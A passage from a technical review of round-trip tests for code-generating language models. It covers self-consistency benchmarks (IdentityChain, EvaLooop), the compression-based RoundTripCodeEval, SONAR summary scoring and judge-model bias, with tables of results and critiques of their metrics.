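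By these percentages, GPT-4 preserved 104 of its 122 correct programs (85%) and 20 of its 41 incorrect ones (49%). GPT-3.5 preserved 66 of 117 correct programs (56%) and 16 of 46 incorrect ones (35%). About a sixth of GPT-4's self-consistent results were preserved mistakes, but its advantage over GPT-3.5 in self-consistency came mostly from preserving more correct programs.

Both models preserved correct programs more often than incorrect ones. One likely reason is that problems a model can solve also tend to be easier to describe. A correct program also does something people commonly ask for, whereas a program with a bug may need an unusual description. Either way, a more accurate model will tend to be more self-consistent.

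GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were much closer on 257 problems from MBPP, with SC₅ at 82.5% and 76.3% respectively. MBPP has fewer tests per problem, so they are less likely to catch a changed program. The large gap on HumanEval may therefore be the better measurement, but it depends on the problems and tests.

Min and colleagues give several examples of a more accurate model being less self-consistent. On HumanEval, GPT-4-Turbo solved ten more problems than GPT-4 but was self-consistent on 13 fewer, and it was also more accurate but less self-consistent on MBPP. StarChat-Beta scored higher than the smaller Code Llama-Instruct model on pass@1 but lower on SC₅, on both benchmarks. Another example is weak because the difference amounts to a single problem. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoderBase had an SSC₅ of 8.6% on HumanEval, compared with 8.0% for the version twice its size.

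Min and colleagues also looked through the failed chains and identified three weaknesses:

- Models overlook data types, and so misread how a program stores or handles its values.
- Models describe logic that the code states explicitly but miss what it implies. For example, they mention the condition in an `if` statement but not what happens when the condition is false.
- Models are poor at predicting what code returns. They often describe a program correctly and then add an example with the wrong output.

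They illustrate each weakness with one or two examples but do not count how often it occurs, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### EvaLooop and its score

Fang and colleagues object that a model can score well on IdentityChain by repeating an error. Their method, EvaLooop, tests every program against the expected answers. If the program passes, the model describes it and writes a new one from the description. The process ends at the first failed test or after ten successful loops. The tasks come from MBPP Plus, a cleaned-up version of MBPP with about 35 times as many tests.

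The objection applies to SCₙ but not to SSCₙ, which already requires a correct first program. Fang and colleagues describe IdentityChain as a single round trip, but it runs for five steps. EvaLooop is better understood as a longer test of strong self-consistency, with many more models and tests.

Their example of a repeated error is also questionable. Task 119 asks for the element of a sorted list that is not repeated. The model twice wrote a search that assumes there is exactly one such element, and the search failed on test lists with several. The assumption is a reasonable reading because the task asks for *the* element, and the description doesn't determine which one to return if there are several.

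EvaLooop summarizes a model's results as its Average Sustainable Loops (ASL):

ASL = Σ (nᵢ · i² · sᵢ) / (M · T), summed over i from 1 to M

Here M is the maximum number of loops, T is the number of tasks, and nᵢ is the number of tasks with exactly i successful loops. The factor sᵢ measures how similar the successive prompts were. Each successful loop scores 1, except the last one before a failure. For that loop, GPT-4 Turbo compares the prompt that worked with the next one, which didn't, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. The factor sᵢ is the average of these scores, taken first over each task's successful loops and then over the nᵢ tasks.

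Take ten tasks, of which five survive all ten loops and five fail after two. If the similarity at each failure is 0.8, then s₂ = (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9, and

ASL = (5 · 10² · 1 + 5 · 2² · 0.9) / (10 · 10) = (500 + 18) / 100 = 5.18

The plain average is (5 · 10 + 5 · 2) / 10 = 6 loops, so ASL, despite its name, isn't the average number of loops that a model sustains. The formula squares i, so a task that survives ten loops contributes 25 times as much as one that survives two, before any reduction for similarity. If all ten tasks instead survived six loops with a similarity of 1, the plain average would still be 6, but the ASL would be 3.6.

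The similarity judgement makes little difference to the score in this example. The ASL would have been 5.10 if GPT-4 Turbo had rated every failure 0, and 5.20 if it had rated every failure 1. Three experts who reviewed 100 of its ratings agreed with 92% of them.

ASL also depends heavily on first-attempt accuracy. A task the model fails immediately contributes nothing, and no task can contribute more than 10, so a model's ASL can't exceed ten times its pass@1 (as a fraction). Dividing the ASL by this maximum gives a rough measure of how well the model preserved the programs it got right.

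| Model | pass@1 (%) | ASL | ASL as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.8 | 7.317 | 89% |
| o3-mini | 81.5 | 7.456 | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507 version) | 78.9 | 7.689 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7 | 7.355 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 7.039 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 64.6 | 5.423 | 84% |
| Codestral-22B | 60.7 | 5.443 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 2.640 | 45% |

Qwen3 initially solved fewer tasks than o4-mini but still solved a larger share of those tasks after repeated round trips. Codestral's share was about the same as o4-mini's despite a much lower pass@1, although the tasks it solved were probably easier. These results are better evidence than the ASL ranking that consistency is distinct from correctness, because ASL combines the two.

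### Results for 96 models

Fang and colleagues tested 96 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4 had the highest ASL at 7.786, and an early DeepSeek coding model had the lowest at 1.107. Pass@1 typically fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points over ten loops, a loss of 10 to 180 of the 378 tasks in MBPP Plus.

Ranking the models by ASL instead of pass@1 changed the position of 88 of them, by an average of 6.9 places. (The paper's conclusion gives the number as 85.) About nine in ten pairs of models still kept the same order. Many of the models have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change could move one of them several places. Those in tenth to thirteenth place, for example, are within 0.04 of one another.

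Some models did fall far in the ranking, Llama-4-Scout by 29 places and GLM-4-32B by 26. Prompt wording may account for some of these falls. Fang and colleagues tried five other wordings of the request for a description on 13 models. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but some individual scores changed dramatically. One wording cut OpenCoder-8B's score from 6.490 to 2.913, and another raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.640 to 5.189, or 89% of its maximum. Llama-3.1-8B's poor result in the table may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability to preserve a program.

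The prompts also make the task easier. In the published example, task 472, the prompt contains a test as well as a description, and the test is still there in the fifth loop. The test gives the model the function's name, the kind of input to expect and one correct answer, even if the description omits them. IdentityChain hides the function's name for this reason, so scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

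Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify 5,487 failures that occurred after the first loop. In 62.7% of them, it judged the description still equivalent to the original task and attributed the failure to the code-writing step. It attributed the other 37.3% to the description. These shares depend on how strictly GPT-5.2 judged equivalence. Task 472, where the ban on repeats disappeared from the description, shows how easy it is to miss a lost requirement. Experts reviewed the similarity ratings but not this classification, so the true share of bad descriptions could be higher.

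Even an equivalent description can make a task harder. Fang and colleagues collected 46 descriptions from the loops that stayed close to the original task but caused at least five models to fail. Nineteen prescribed a method as well as a result. For example, one task was originally to find the largest sum, but the new description required Kadane's algorithm, a particular way of finding it. Another 17 rephrased the task in more formal or wordy language, and the other 10 changed a definition or dropped a useful hint.

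They then gave the original and new descriptions to 30 strong models. In the worst case, 18 models solved the task with the original description but failed with the new one. Across the 20 worst tasks, there were 183 cases where a model succeeded only with the original description and 29 where it succeeded only with the new one. The researchers selected these descriptions because they had caused failures, so the figures show that rewording can cause failures but not how often it does.

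### How errors build up

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preserved more programs over five steps of IdentityChain than they would have if every step had the same chance of changing a program. GPT-4 preserved 84.0% of programs over one step and 76.1% over five, whereas a constant rate would give 0.84⁵, or about 42%. For GPT-3.5, a constant rate would give 6% over five steps, but it preserved 50.3%.

The prediction fails because the risk of failure isn't the same for every program. Programs that are hard to describe tend to fail on the first trip or two, so mostly easy ones remain. Greedy decoding also lets a chain settle into a loop, so once a model produces the same description twice, it will never make a new mistake on that program.

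Varied tasks prevent this settling. In the document-editing test by Laban and colleagues, each run rotated through a series of different edits, repeating them only after using them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest models they tested in early 2026, lost an average of 25% of a document's content over ten round trips. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. When the researchers extended the test to 50 trips for four models, losses slowed but continued, and GPT-5.4 ended with less than 60% of the content preserved. Repeating a single edit did less damage than rotating through several, as the settling explanation predicts.

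A few large errors caused about 80% of the total loss. Laban and colleagues call these critical failures, meaning round trips that lower the score by at least 10 points. Over ten trips, at least one occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 96% of GPT-4o's. The smooth average curve therefore doesn't show that in some runs a document survives almost intact for several trips and then loses much of its content at once. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the strongest mainly altered it, which users may find harder to notice.

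Losses grew with document length. For GPT-5.4, each additional 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The functions in IdentityChain and EvaLooop are mostly a few lines long, so results from those tests may underestimate the losses on larger programs. Most models kept whole Python files intact in the document experiment, where an edit could keep all of the original code. That may not hold for round trips through a short description, which always leaves something out.

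Relaying a message repeatedly doesn't have to cause much loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model relayed a message through six steps with instructions to preserve its content. Recall on questions about the content was still at least 0.973 at the end, whatever the message format. The paper concludes that severe losses require either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. A round trip transforms a program into a description and then back into code, so even a strong model may lose information that it would have kept by simply relaying the program.

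### Whether consistency is separate from accuracy

Allamanis and colleagues present RTC as closely correlated with pass@1, while Min and Fang and their colleagues present self-consistency as a property that pass@1 does not measure. Their data are more similar than their conclusions. The table shows how often each measure ranks a pair of models in the opposite order from pass@1. The RTC figures are calculated from the rank correlations for seven models.

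| Measure | Who wrote the first program | Must the first program be correct? | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTC, HumanEval | a person | yes | 1 of 21 |
| RTC, ARCADE | a person | yes | 2 of 21 |
| SC₅, HumanEval | the model | no | 12 of 78 |
| ASL, MBPP Plus | the model | yes | nearly 1 in 10 |

RTC on ARCADE and ASL on MBPP Plus disagree with pass@1 about equally often. Allamanis and colleagues emphasized the pairs that agree because they wanted a substitute for pass@1, while Fang and colleagues emphasized the changes in rank because they wanted to show that pass@1 isn't enough. SC₅ also correlates with pass@1 at 0.92 across the thirteen models, close to the 0.95 that Allamanis and colleagues first reported for RTC. All of these correlations are higher because they include models of very different strength.

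The definitions explain some of the remaining difference. Under SC₅, a model earns credit for preserving a wrong program, and SC₅ differs from pass@1 most often. RTC starts from correct code. Under ASL, a model earns no credit for a task it fails at first, which ties ASL directly to pass@1. All three methods also require the model to write code from a description, which is the skill pass@1 measures.

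Unlike pass@1, the SC scores also require the model to describe code, and Min and colleagues propose SC₁ as a measure of how accurately it does this. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 27.6 points after one step and 25.8 after five, so almost all of its lead could come from better descriptions. In that case, the separate quality that the scores measure would be accuracy at describing code.

Showing that consistency is more than skill at both tasks would require models that are equally good at them but diverge over repeated trips. StarChat-Beta and the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase come close. They solved 41 and 40 of the HumanEval problems, respectively, and were self-consistent after one step on 32 and 31. After five steps, StarChat-Beta was self-consistent on 18 and StarCoderBase on 26. These numbers are small, and this pair stands out among many possible pairs, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 diverged in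 the same way when editing documents.

In the exact-recovery test of *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, models that reviewed their own failed attempts improved only in the first round of revision. If that also holds for descriptions and programs, asking a model to check its own work will not be enough to keep a long chain of round trips from drifting.

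## Does a round trip show that a model understands the code?

Min and colleagues argue that a model that changes the behaviour of its own program in a round trip is unreliable and also "reveals a lack of understanding" of the meaning that code and natural language share. Other researchers rely on the same argument when they treat success as evidence that a model does understand.

### The argument

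1. A program and an unambiguous description of it have the same meaning, and a model that understands code maps both to that meaning.
2. Such a model can therefore go from a program to a description and back without changing what the program does.
3. So a model that changes the program's behaviour does not understand the code.
4. A model that preserves the behaviour probably does understand it.

Min and colleagues assert the first three steps. They assume that every valid program and every unambiguous description has exactly one meaning, but they don't define meaning. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 writes a correct program, describes it correctly, and then writes a program from its own description that behaves differently. They conclude from this one case that GPT-3.5 doesn't understand the underlying meaning.

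Step 4 comes from *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, where Maveli, Vergari and Cohen argue that a successful round trip is better evidence of "deep semantic code understanding" than success in one direction. Their round trips use compressed data instead of descriptions. Allamanis and colleagues make neither claim and present RTC as a measure of how well a model describes and writes code.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if a model that understands the code never fails. Step 4 is a judgement about probabilities. Suppose a model that understands a certain function passes 90% of the time, and a model that doesn't passes 60% of the time because the function is easy to guess. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model understands by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and a failure multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Objections to step 3 are reasons to lower the 90%, and objections to step 4 are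 reasons to raise the 60%.

### Why a model might fail despite understanding

A good description can leave details open. For example, a function might return the most common word in a text and, if several words tie, the one that appears first. Most programmers would accept "returns the most common word" as a summary. A program written from that summary might instead return the tied word that appears last, which is a fair reading of the summary but changes the behaviour.

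Min and colleagues' definition excludes this case because it covers only unambiguous descriptions, but their test doesn't check whether the model's own descriptions are unambiguous. Dristi and Dwyer's method for scoring summaries, SONAR, even measures openness as a quality in its own right. It generates several programs from a summary and rates the summary as more abstract the more those programs vary. Ideally a summary leaves the implementation open and fixes the behaviour, but a short one may do neither.

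Researchers can ask for descriptions that state how the code handles ties, empty inputs and errors, and can allow longer descriptions. This reduces omissions but also makes it easier for the model to copy the code into the description. With a limit of 128 characters, even a programmer who fully understood a function might leave out its rule for ties, so a low score under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the code.

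A model may also fail because it has had no practice at the task. Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, had one model turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols and another recover the expression from it. An algebra program checked whether the two expressions were equivalent. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, recovered 0.1% of expressions from its own word problems, partly because only about 20% of those problems avoided symbols. After training on about 3,600 examples with the same operators but different letters and numbers, it recovered 61.8%. The original score of 0.1% doesn't show whether the training taught the model to understand the expressions or only to write in the form the test required.

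### Finding the step that went wrong

As task 472 showed, a failed round trip doesn't reveal which step went wrong. In Min and colleagues' GPT-3.5 example, people could read the description and see that it was right, but having people check descriptions of thousands of programs is expensive.

An easier way is to give the same description to other models. If they write correct code from it, the description was adequate and the first model failed at writing the code. Allamanis and colleagues decided against mixing models because a model that writes code well would score badly if it received another model's poor descriptions. Suau and colleagues avoid this problem by testing all pairings of 16 models on 2,450 expressions. The table gives the percentage of expressions recovered for the four commercial models.

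| Reader | Haiku 4.5 describes | GPT-5 describes | Gemini 3 Flash describes | Gemini 3.1 Pro describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.6 | 79.1 | 56.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5 | 64.7 | 91.3 | 64.5 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 89.3 | 60.6 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 92.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 score almost the same when each does both halves of the round trip. When GPT-5 writes the word problems, Flash recovers 89.3% of the expressions and Haiku recovers 79.1%. This suggests that Flash is good at interpreting word problems and loses accuracy mainly when writing them, while Haiku is weaker at interpreting them too.

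Suau and colleagues attributed each failure to the describer or the reader by checking whether any of the 16 readers recovered the original expression from the word problem. If at least one did, they counted the word problem as adequate and attributed the failures to the readers that failed. If none did, they attributed the failures to the describer. By this rule, describers caused 73.6% of failures.

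A larger panel of readers should lower this figure, because an extra reader can clear a describer of blame but can't add any. Smaller panels gave higher figures, up to 91.1%, which is why Suau and colleagues call theirs a minimum. The figure also depends heavily on which model writes the descriptions. When the commercial models wrote them, 60% to 97% of the failures were the readers' fault. All of these results come from arithmetic, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Suau and colleagues caution that their method doesn't transfer directly to writing programs.

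Another option is to replace the model's description with a human one. If the model then writes correct code, its own description probably caused the round trip to fail. Allamanis and colleagues' results on code edits allow this comparison. Gemini Pro reproduced 19.4% of edits from the human review comments and 12.9% from its own descriptions, while Gemini Nano 2 reproduced 11.7% and 5.2%.

This comparison doesn't establish that the models' descriptions were worse, because the two conditions differ in other ways. The researchers sampled the models' descriptions at a high temperature, which makes them more erratic. Some human comments also don't match the edit. For example, one comment asked the programmer to check whether another program had finished. Gemini Pro followed it sensibly, but the result counted as wrong. On HumanEval, the human docstrings include examples of inputs and outputs,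 which nobody asked the models to provide. A fairer comparison would have programmers write descriptions under the same instructions and length limit as the model.

Researchers can also check the description without turning it back into code. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this for formal specifications, which state, precisely enough for software to check, what a program must guarantee. One model describes the specification in English without being given the original requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification kept everything except the last element. The first model described this accurately even though the specification was named `remove_front`, and the second model detected the mismatch.

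Across four formal languages, the method scored 87.9% to 93.1%, averaging its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful specifications. A single model that saw the requirement and the specification together scored 79.6% to 84.0%. Letting the describer see the requirement lowered the method's score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, probably because the describer then tended to repeat what it had read. Separating the steps helped weak judges most and made almost no difference for the strongest. The method needs a written requirement, which most existing code lacks.

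### Why a model might pass without understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains when it is justified to infer understanding from a few correct answers, as teachers do. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a well-chosen set of questions can rule them all out. The same questions may not be enough to test a model, which might misunderstand the concept in ways that no person would.

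Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when asked for an example of a concept they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the concepts came from programming, but a model could similarly describe code correctly without understanding it.

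A model can also do well on one test against its own output and poorly on another. When models judged examples they had written earlier, o3-mini scored 0.03 for incoherence and GPT-4o scored 0.64, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance. When models graded their own answers to questions they had made up, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.66 to GPT-4o's 0.46.

A person who describes an unfamiliar function and later rebuilds it from the description has almost certainly understood it. A model might do the same without understanding the function. Min and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a model that always writes the same program. It passes whenever the round trip starts from that program, so starting from many different programs, as RTC does, is enough to detect it.

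In a less extreme version that is harder to catch, a model may have memorized the usual way of writing a function and produce it whenever a description suggests that function. It will pass the round-trip test whenever the original is the usual version. Testing on code written after the model was trained helps, though new code contains many familiar pieces. Researchers can also make a small change to a well-known function, such as a sort that puts negative numbers last, and see whether the model restores the standard behaviour. Suau and colleagues avoid memorized answers by generating expressions at random, but random expressions don't resemble real software.

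A description may also just restate the code. RTC's length limit discourages this, and Suau and colleagues reject any word problem that contains mathematical symbols, but a model can still spell out the code in words. Among the 12 open-weight (downloadable) models they tested, the share of arithmetic vocabulary in a word problem was the second most important predictor of success, after the size of the describing model. Word problems that stay close to the expression's own operations are evidently easier to turn back into code, so a model may score well by transcribing the code literally.

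The surrounding file can also reveal the answer. Renaming functions removes one clue, and forward lift subtracts what a model can guess without a description. But variable names and calls elsewhere in the file remain, and an average lift doesn't show whether the model used the description in any particular case. Amster and colleagues found a similar clue in their own prompts, where test-case names could reveal how each case was made, so they removed the names. They also added 1,029 specifications that they had rewritten without changing the meaning, because otherwise a judge could have scored well just by rejecting anything that looked edited.

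Finally, a model may follow its own conventions both when it writes a description and when it reads one. Suppose it writes "between 1 and 10" for a range that excludes 10, and reads the phrase the same way. The round trip will produce an equivalent program, but the description will mislead other readers. Min and colleagues assume that a wrong description almost never leads back to an equivalent program. This would be reasonable if errors in the two steps were independent, but one model performs both. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign of a correct forward translation.

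Using a different model as the reader tests for private conventions, and Suau and colleagues found no sign of them. For every model in the table above, the best reader of its word problems is another model. Among the open-weight models, whether the reader came from the same family as the describer hardly affected success. Models trained on similar text could still share a convention that people don't, and only testing with human readers would reveal it.

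### RoundTripCodeEval: a test without natural language

RoundTripCodeEval, a benchmark by Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, avoids disputes over wording by removing the descriptions. It uses pairs of programs, one that compresses a text and one that restores it exactly. The model sees only one of the two and has to work out the result of that program or of the missing one, without running any code. Each text therefore gives four tasks, since the model has to both compress and decompress with either program in view.

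The benchmark has 250 inputs for each of four algorithms, including short strings, log lines and configuration files:

- Run-length encoding replaces repeated characters with a count, so `aaabbbcc` becomes `a3b3c2`.
- LZW replaces sequences of characters with numbers from a dictionary that grows as it reads the text.
- Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number between 0 and 1.
- Huffman coding gives common characters shorter codes.

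The researchers tested 15 open models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of inputs on which QwQ-32B, the strongest, gave the correct answer in at least one of five attempts.

| Algorithm | Compress, compressor shown | Compress, decompressor shown | Decompress, decompressor shown | Decompress, compressor shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6 | 66.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
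| LZW | 18.0 | 18.7 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Arithmetic | 27.6 | 41.6 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Huffman | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 |

Other models did worse. On run-length compression with the compressor shown, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reached 39.1%, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B 26.4%, Codestral-22B 13.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 4.4% and Llama-3.2-1B 0%. With Huffman coding, no model compressed any text correctly when given the compressor. When the models were given the decompressor, only Phi-3.5-mini succeeded, on one of 250 texts.

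Maveli and colleagues conclude that current language models lack the "internal coherence" needed to reason reliably about code in both directions. This would follow if the models did well in each direction separately but then contradicted themselves. They report that this happens frequently, but their tables score the four tasks separately, with no combined figure. When shown the matching program, QwQ-32B compresses 57.6% of the run-length inputs and decompresses 53.2%, so the share it solves in both directions could be anywhere from 10.8% to 53.2%. If it were 53.2%, the model would be able to compress every text it can decompress, and the difficulty of some inputs would be enough to explain the failures.

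QwQ-32B also scored higher when shown the opposite program in every comparison where it scored above zero, so the results don't show that reversing a program is the obstacle. Maveli and colleagues suggest that for run-length and arithmetic coding, reversing the decompressor is simpler than following the compressor. The model may also have recognized these well-known algorithms and relied on what it already knew about them.

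Long inputs require a lot of bookkeeping. In a slightly larger group of models, 17 of 19 handled the string `CCCGGGCCCGGG` correctly under run-length encoding, while none handled the hardest DNA-like strings, which were much longer. A model that has learned the rule but gets 1% of characters wrong would process 100 characters without error only 37% of the time, and 300 characters 5% of the time. The prompts also tell models to leave out any reasoning, so a model that generates no reasoning before its answer has nowhere to track its progress.

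For arithmetic coding, the grading also accepts any number within 0.001 of the correct one, which isn't precise enough to recover the text. For `ABABABAB`, counting one end marker, the numbers that decode correctly span only (4/9)⁸ · (1/9), or about 0.00017, so a model can be marked correct for a number that decodes to something else. The programs also store the result as a floating-point number with about 53 bits of precision. A text that needs three bits per character uses up that precision after about 18 characters, and some inputs are several hundred characters long. Nobody could recover those texts from the number alone, which may explain part of QwQ-32B's fall from 27.6% to 2.3%.

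After QwQ-32B trained on fewer than 100 worked examples per algorithm, its LZW score rose from 18.0% to 87.5% for compression and from 12.6% to 62.5% for decompression, but its Huffman compression score stayed at zero. Maveli and colleagues argue that the model learned the surface form of the examples without learning the principle. The size of the gain is uncertain because the examples came from the benchmark's own inputs and, judging by the percentages, few inputs probably remained for testing. Still, an improvement in both directions is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason coherently.

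The conclusion also covers models much stronger than those tested. In Suau and colleagues' study, open-weight models about the same size as RoundTripCodeEval's recovered an average of 9.4% of expressions when paired with one another, while the four commercial models averaged 74.7%. But *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were not fully consistent at tasks such as comparing points on a line, and that smaller models were highly inconsistent. RoundTripCodeEval shows that 15 small and medium-sized models could not reliably carry out compression algorithms by reasoning alone, which is a narrower finding than that language models in general lack internal coherence.

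## What model-written descriptions include, omit and change

A model can pass a round trip with a description that only spells the code out in words. It can also fail with one that reads well, as Gemini Pro did when it left a condition out of its description of the more-itertools function. A pass or a fail is therefore weak evidence of what models put into their descriptions. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review by Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, found that most studies of prompted code summarization instead compare a description's wording with a human reference. But two good descriptions of the same function may share few words. Dristi and Dwyer designed SONAR to measure several qualities of a description separately, without a reference.

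### How SONAR scores a summary

SONAR assigns four scores between 0 and 1 to a summary of a program. Three of them depend on code that models write from the summary. These models also receive the function's name, the names and types of its inputs, and any import statements.

Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one program x̂ from the summary s. The correctness score C(x, s) is the share of fuzzed inputs on which x̂ and the original program x give the same output.

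For abstraction, three models write three programs each, with instructions to follow any implementation details in the summary and to choose freely otherwise. SONAR then compares all 36 pairs of programs. The similarity of a pair is the average of two overlaps, one between the programs' structures and one between their words:

A(x, s) = 1 − average similarity of the 36 pairs

For conciseness, a model shortens the summary three times, producing s₁, s₂ and s₃, and Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a program from each:

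N(x, s) = 1 − max(r₁, r₂, r₃)

Here rᵢ is the share of the text removed, 1 − |sᵢ| / |s|, if the program written from sᵢ behaves like x̂ on every input tried, and 0 otherwise. Conciseness is the share of the summary left in the shortest version that still works. For example, if the shortened versions keep 80%, 60% and 30% of the summary and only the first two preserve the behaviour, the values of r are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the conciseness is 0.6.

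Fluency measures how predictable the summary's wording is to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Unlike the other measures, it is calculated without the code.

Two summaries of the strict program from task 472 show the difference between correctness and abstraction. The first lists the program's steps: return False for an empty list, compare the maximum minus the minimum plus one with the length, then compare two sets. The second says that the program checks whether a list is a run of consecutive integers without repeats, in any order, and rejects an empty list. Both specify the behaviour completely. Nine programs written from the first summary would probably be nearly identical, but given the second, one model might sort the list and another might use sets.

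### Accurate summaries that stay close to the code

Dristi and Dwyer report that SONAR agreed with human preferences more often than the judge models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with the largest lead on correctness. Agreement on abstraction was 87% for SONAR, 76% for Gemini and 77% for Claude, and agreement on conciseness was 87%, 62% and 79%, respectively. A judge can identify a summary that is wordy or full of code details from the text alone, but has to work out what the code does to identify one that is wrong.

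They then scored summaries of 500 Python functions by 11 models. The functions were all 164 from HumanEval and 112 each from MBPP, BigCodeBench and The Vault, the last two of which contain more complex code. Most models scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on correctness but only between 0.25 and 0.50 on abstraction. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 on correctness and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.87, while Phi-3.5 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was close behind at 0.82.

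The researchers looked through Gemini's summaries and found that they often describe the implementation step by step and reuse words from the code. This preserves the behaviour, but it ties the summary to one way of writing the program and makes it long. Gemini's conciseness of 0.42 means that, on average, a model could cut more than half the text without changing how the regenerated program behaved.

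Models narrate code step by step partly because their prompts don't ask for anything else. When the prompt named the four qualities or included two example summaries, abstraction rose by up to 10 percentage points and conciseness by up to 6, while correctness stayed about the same.

The abstraction scores of 0.25 to 0.50 aren't as low as they look, because a score of 1 would require nine programs for the same task to have no structure or words in common, which is hardly possible. There is no human score for comparison because models wrote all the summaries. Vague summaries also raise the score, since nine programs written from a summary like "processes the list" will differ greatly because each is a guess. This may be why CodeT5, a small older model, had higher abstraction than most of the others and lower correctness.

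Correctness scores are probably somewhat generous. The code-writing model is given the function's name and may have been trained on the HumanEval and MBPP problems, so it can fill in what a summary leaves out. SONAR also gives partial credit, so a summary that omits a rare case may lose only a few hundredths of a point, whereas RTC counts a program as wrong if it fails a single test. The choice of code-writing model matters less. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with either of two open models changed the correctness scores by about 0.05 on average and mostly kept the summaries in the same order.

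Dristi and Dwyer also tested whether better summaries help models with later work. They gave models the summaries of HumanEval and MBPP functions, set them four tasks, and scored two of the tasks in two ways. The table shows rank correlations between SONAR's scores and the task results. Its last column gives the highest correlation for any of five measures that compare a summary with a human-written description.

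| Result on the later task | Correctness | Abstraction | Best reference-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the equivalent Java function | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Writing a correct Java version | 0.41 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
| Variety among five Java versions | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Writing a correct version optimized for speed | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| Speed gained | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Writing correct test assertions | 0.41 | −0.21 | 0.20 |

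The highest correlation, 0.59, is partly to be expected, because SONAR's correctness score measures whether a model can write a correct Python program from the summary, and the speed task requires nearly the same thing. Writing test assertions is a more independent check, with a correlation of 0.41. Abstract summaries did worse on that task, presumably because predicting exact outputs requires the details they leave out, but they led to more varied Java programs. Conciseness and fluency made almost no difference to any of the results, although human readers value both.

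### What a judge model rewards

A language model acting as judge can rate model-written summaries of code well above human-written ones. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on functions in ten programming languages. GPT-4o rated each summary from 1 to 5 for accuracy, conciseness and informativeness, and the researchers multiplied the ratings by 20 to get percentages. GPT-5 scored 98.4%, and the weakest model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, scored 64.2%. The programmers' own docstrings scored 44.6%.

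Since the lowest possible rating is 1, the scale starts at 20%, and the human score corresponds to about 2.2 out of 5. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how short docstrings are. Programmers write them for coworkers who can see the code and often know the project, so a few words may be enough. The evaluation also kept only the first sentence of every text, which removed any later explanation of inputs or errors. The low rating therefore doesn't show that people describe code worse than models do.

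The first-sentence rule distorted some model scores too. o3-mini scored 23.0% on Python, barely above the minimum, but between 82.9% and 87.2% on the other nine languages. Gao and colleagues link this to models that put some reasoning before the summary. They also warn that GPT-4o may favour certain phrasings or lengths, as well as summaries from related models.

SONAR runs code, so it can detect when a fluent summary gets a boundary condition wrong, but it works only on code that can run and can't measure whether a reader would learn what the function is for. TREAT's judge, GPT-4o, can rate fragments in any language and reward a clear statement of purpose. But its evaluation doesn't test whether that statement is true, and the SONAR comparison suggests that even much stronger judges often miss such errors. GPT-5's 98.4% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o rates its summaries highly, but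 weaker evidence that they are correct.

### Descriptions that follow the names

Models often infer a program's purpose from the names in its code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, gave GPT-4o a Python implementation of the game Minesweeper, and it correctly identified the game. They then replaced informative names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won` without changing what the program does. This time GPT-4o described the code line by line, as updates to a grid, and never mentioned a game.

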